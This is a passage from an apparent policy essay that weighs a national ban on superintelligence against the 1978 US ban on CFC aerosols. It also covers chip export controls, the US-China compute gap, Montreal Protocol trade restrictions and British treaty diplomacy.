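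None of these three governments is known to have proposed using its position this way. All three depend on the United States for their security, and Taiwan also relies on it for weapons. Washington can also put pressure on ASML, because its machines contain American parts. If these countries imposed an embargo against American wishes, they would lose some of their most valuable exports and might lose American protection, so they could much more easily join an American ban than force one.

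### The aerosol ban of 1978

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs from products such as spray cans were rising into the atmosphere and destroying ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States was the leading producer. *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (Train, 1976) put its share of the two main CFCs at about 40%, compared with 37% for Western Europe. Russell Train, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had already asked America's NATO allies to phase out unnecessary CFC sprays too.

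The United States didn't wait for them. In March 1978 three federal agencies ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays, as EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) describes. Producers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols that October, and companies had to stop filling cans with them in December. Train had estimated that restricting these uses would cut American demand for CFCs to 47% of its 1975 level. The Montreal Protocol, the first treaty to limit CFCs, came nine years after the order.

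So a country with a large share of production can act first and make a significant difference. The ban was affordable mainly because companies had cheap substitutes, such as other gases or a mechanical pump. It also affected only a third to a half of American aerosol cans, according to the CPSC, the consumer safety agency. Most of the others already used different propellants. The government exempted some medical inhalers and aircraft maintenance sprays, and left refrigerators and air conditioners for later.

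Some companies had stopped using CFCs in aerosols before the law required it. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, describe how SC Johnson and others sold CFC-free sprays and advertised against their competitors. They write that almost every American company had switched before the ban. That seems exaggerated, because EPA figures show that aerosols still released about 300 million pounds of CFCs in 1977, though this was down from 511 million in 1973.

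A narrow ban on superintelligence would share some of these advantages. Nobody sells a superintelligence, so no customer would lose a product when the law took effect. If the law left precursors alone, companies could keep selling and improving their models, but the ban would stop very little until a company came close to building a superintelligence. A ban that covered precursors would be more like banning refrigerators in 1978 with no replacement ready, because companies already earn money from models with some of the restricted abilities.

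Other conditions that helped the American ban on CFC aerosols are missing for superintelligence. No frontier developer has given up superintelligence and advertised the fact, as SC Johnson did with CFCs. No government in 1978 thought that CFC aerosols would decide the balance of power. Every pound of CFCs that Americans didn't release also reduced the damage a little, whatever other countries did, whereas one laboratory that built superintelligence could undo the benefit of stopping all the rest.

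Even with CFCs, countries could achieve only so much by acting alone. Barbara Blum, the EPA's deputy head, said in *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1980) that Sweden, Norway and Canada had banned CFC propellants and that the European Economic Community had agreed to cut aerosol use by 30%. But she said no single country's action could ever eliminate the problem. World production later started to rise again as companies found new uses for the gases, according to a Clinton White House history.

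### If a rival took the lead

Opponents of a national ban argue that a rival would take the lead. If the United States stopped, they say, China would end up with the world's most powerful AI even if Chinese companies never built superintelligence. The small gap between the two countries supports this argument. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Both countries have released stronger models since, but a rival that close wouldn't need long to catch up with a competitor that had stopped.

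Going much further would be harder, because China has about one-seventh of America's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory chips.

For a rough estimate of how long chip controls might delay China, suppose that building superintelligence would take all the AI computing power America has now, and that China's supply stayed the same. If the compute needed kept halving every eight months, as in Epoch AI's central estimate, China could build it after about 23 months. It could take less time if China kept adding chips, or more if its researchers could no longer learn from new American models. Chip controls would therefore give governments time to negotiate, but they wouldn't keep China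 behind permanently.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the United States could pass one while also tightening its chip controls and offering a treaty. To give rivals a reason to stop, it could let countries buy advanced chips for other uses only if they adopted the same ban and accepted inspections. Congress could also make the ban lapse if China hadn't joined by a certain date, which would limit the risk to America.

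The later history of CFCs supports this reply. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and Andersen and colleagues think this is one reason it had an effect so quickly. Its members eventually phased out 99% of the substances it controlled. Trade restrictions weren't the only reason for this, because scientists had announced the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and industry was developing new substitutes. But with the restrictions in place, a country could no longer profit from other countries' restraint by staying outside the agreement.

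China's suspicion of American motives would be a serious obstacle. Its main complaint is about chip controls, so an offer to relax them in return for a verified ban might help, and the two governments' dialogue on AI would be an obvious place to make it. Lord Browne argues in an article for RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree, because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. This is true only of governments that believe nobody could control it, since a leader who expects to stay in control has a strong reason to build it first.

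Britain has much less to withhold or offer. If it stopped alone, the work would probably go to American companies before Chinese ones, so the objection that rivals would benefit is weaker on security grounds and stronger on economic ones. It could still propose the treaty, since it leads the G20 in 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a comparison with Harold Macmillan, the prime minister who mediated between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but by then both leaders wanted an agreement.
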